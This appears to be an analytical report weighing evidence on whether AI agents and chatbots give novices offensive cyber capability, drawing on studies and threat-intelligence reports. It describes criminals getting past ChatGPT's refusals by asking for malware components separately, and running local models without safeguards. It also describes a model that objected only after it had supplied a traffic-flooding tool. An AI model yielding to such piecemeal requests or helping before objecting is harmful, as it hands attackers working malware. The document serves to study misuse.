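Participants in the RAND study used AI as a chatbot, so they had to understand its answers, run the commands and work out what had gone wrong. An AI agent can do much of this itself by running a command, reading the error and trying again. A novice's failure with a 2025 chatbot is therefore weak evidence about what the same person could do with a 2026 agent.

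For RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (2026), Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Participants in the earlier study had been allowed eight hours. The researchers put no meaningful security knowledge in their prompts and intervened only a little, to deal with processes that had stopped responding.

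Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve these challenges. This is plausible, but the people using it were researchers, and the systems they attacked had no active defenders. Tests of this kind also leave out the AI that defenders have.

Other tests also show fast progress. Black Hat MEA's *Have AI agents moved from assistants to autonomous hackers?* reports that in earlier tests by the security company Forescout, 55% of models failed at basic vulnerability research and 93% failed to develop an exploit (code that takes advantage of a vulnerability). When Forescout repeated the tests, all the 2026 models completed both vulnerability research tasks and half wrote a simple exploit on their own.

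The AI Security Institute measures progress by how long a human expert would take to do the security tasks that models can complete. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports the institute's February 2026 estimate that this length, at 80% reliability, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. If that rate continued, the tasks would be roughly 20 times longer in December 2026 than at the time of Cato's announcement.

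Simonovich's program was a small programming job by comparison. By late 2026 there was little reason to doubt that leading models could write something like it without a skilled person correcting the code. The remaining questions were whether a model would produce such a program when asked and what a beginner could do with it afterwards.

### What AI companies have seen criminals do

In October 2025 OpenAI described two groups that had asked for code much like Simonovich's. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) covers accounts that appeared to belong to Russian-speaking criminal groups. ChatGPT refused their direct requests for malware, so the users asked for components, including code to read logins saved in browsers, and probably assembled them elsewhere. OpenAI wrote that the components were not "inherently malicious", a phrase it had also used about Cato's code.

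These users were not beginners. Many of their requests required deep knowledge of Windows, and they returned to the same code over several conversations. Another OpenAI case study with the same main title, *Cyber Operation* (2025), describes Korean-language accounts that worked on scripts for extracting passwords from Chrome and Edge. The accounts' activity overlapped with a phishing campaign against South Korean diplomatic missions, but OpenAI could not establish who ran them.

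In both cases OpenAI found no evidence that its models had given the users capabilities beyond what was publicly available. That is evidence against chatbots adding to the abilities of people who already know what to look for, but a beginner might still gain a lot from a chatbot that finds the public pieces, explains them and fits them together. OpenAI also has an interest in finding that its product made little difference, and it could not verify what the users did outside ChatGPT.

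The person who best fits Cato's description appeared in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025). A UK-based seller had used Claude to develop ransomware and offered it on criminal forums for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic described a "seemingly complete dependency on AI" and thought the seller could not have written the encryption or fixed problems without Claude. The seller was already advertising in January 2025, two months before Cato announced its result.

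If Anthropic judged the seller's skills correctly, someone without the necessary skills had obtained capable malware and was trying to sell it. That supports the modest version of Cato's claim, but it is weaker evidence that beginners can complete attacks, because the buyers would have had to find and infect victims. Anthropic did not report how many people bought the ransomware or whether anyone used it successfully.

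Someone can rely heavily on AI and still be skilled. The same Anthropic report describes a Russian-speaking developer who knew a lot about how Windows works internally but had Claude do much of the programming. Samples of the malware appeared on VirusTotal, a service for scanning suspicious files, within two hours of Claude writing the code. Anthropic filed both cases under "no-code malware", although only the ransomware seller seemed unable to do the work alone.

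Security companies often have only the finished malware to examine, which makes skill even harder to judge. Kaspersky's *Arkanix Stealer* analyses an infostealer that its makers began advertising for rent in October 2025 and seem to have shut down around December. Kaspersky saw signs that the makers had used AI in the code's structure, comments and extensive error logging, and said this might have greatly reduced the time and cost of development. It did not assess how skilled the makers were.

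One version of Arkanix included an unmodified, freely available tool for extracting browser data. Its makers did not need a chatbot for this task, which was the one Simonovich had given to the chatbots. AI may have saved them more work on the rest of the product.

### How much skill still matters

Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) argued that AI makes the biggest difference to people who already have expertise and use AI methodically. Its main example is VoidLink, a sophisticated set of Linux malware. Check Point first thought a team had spent months on it, but later found that a single developer with deep security knowledge had directed an AI programming tool to write more than 88,000 lines of code in under a week.

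Most people Check Point Research saw discussing AI on criminal forums were much less capable. They typed requests for malware as if into a search engine. But forums underrepresent capable criminals, who leave fewer traces there. Check Point learned how VoidLink was made only because its developer accidentally exposed internal files.

In 2026, Cisco Talos, the threat research team of the technology company Cisco, recovered logs of what malicious users had typed into AI tools. It found that novices could make malicious programs that technically worked, but the programs did little and their makers had trouble improving them. One person who understood little about programming, but already seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android TVs, used a model to build a tool for flooding websites with traffic. Its replies began to include objections as the purpose became clearer, but by then it had provided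 the basic tool.

These logs are unusually direct evidence that beginners can get working code. They also suggest that beginners struggle to go further, but people careless enough to leave their logs exposed may be less capable than other criminals.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 560 had used AI to develop malware. The researchers gave each account a risk score based on factors such as the user's intent, the model's contribution and the actual or potential harm. The user's technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (0.28).

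The share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues also saw more people with low or moderate skill using Claude during live attacks, not just to prepare for them. Better detection may explain part of the rise. Claude graded the users' skill from their prompts and use of tools. The sample included only accounts whose activity Anthropic could describe in enough detail.

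Anthropic's finding is compatible with Talos's because Talos looked at the quality of what people produced, while Anthropic scored how dangerous their use of AI appeared to be. An unskilled person can attempt something very harmful and do it badly. Neither company could observe the same people working without AI, so neither measured uplift as the controlled studies do.

By September, Anthropic was making the stronger claim that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers" (*Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, 2026). In one case, a lone hacktivist pursued 42 targets, including European political parties and media organisations, and got into at least 14. Anthropic thinks campaigns like this would have needed many skilled people a year earlier.

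However, the attackers in Anthropic's report also include a Russian espionage group and a Chinese-speaking group with two computing students, one of whom had interned at a security company. Anthropic says that it chose notable rather than typical cases, and that people still picked the targets and reviewed the results. The cases are better evidence that one person can now do a team's work than that beginners can match experts.

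### Models without safeguards

A beginner who cannot get past a chatbot's safeguards might run a downloaded model instead. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) argues that AI is letting people do things without the skill those things used to require, and that big companies' safeguards will not work in the long term. The article predicts that people will share smaller open models that have no safeguards, and describes these models as already "just as good" as the leading commercial ones.

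The criminals that Check Point Research observed a few months earlier wanted to run their own models to avoid refusals and bans, but they complained about unreliable answers and discussed costs of $5,000 to $50,000. One seller of hacking tools called running a local model "more of a burden than something productive". Commercial models remained more useful to them despite the restrictions.

The gap may not last. Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model that anyone can download, was one of only two models to complete the harder exploit task in Forescout's 2026 tests, according to Black Hat MEA. The model is too large for an ordinary home computer, so an unskilled criminal would probably have to rent hardware or pay someone else for access.

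### Cato's later version of the claim

Cato repeated its warning in milder form a year after the original test. In *Highlights from the 2026 Cato CTRL™ Threat Report*, Maor, Cherny and Simonovich (2026) write that the team "confirmed that attack capabilities are no longer limited to highly skilled threat actors". Their summary does not use the term "zero-knowledge threat actor".

As evidence, Maor and colleagues cite new versions of WormGPT, a chatbot without safeguards that can write phishing messages and malicious code, and their own use of ChatGPT's image generator to make fake passports. Neither example shows a beginner making working malware or completing an attack. The new wording is much easier to defend than "any individual, anywhere", because people without great skill could already rent an infostealer to attack others.
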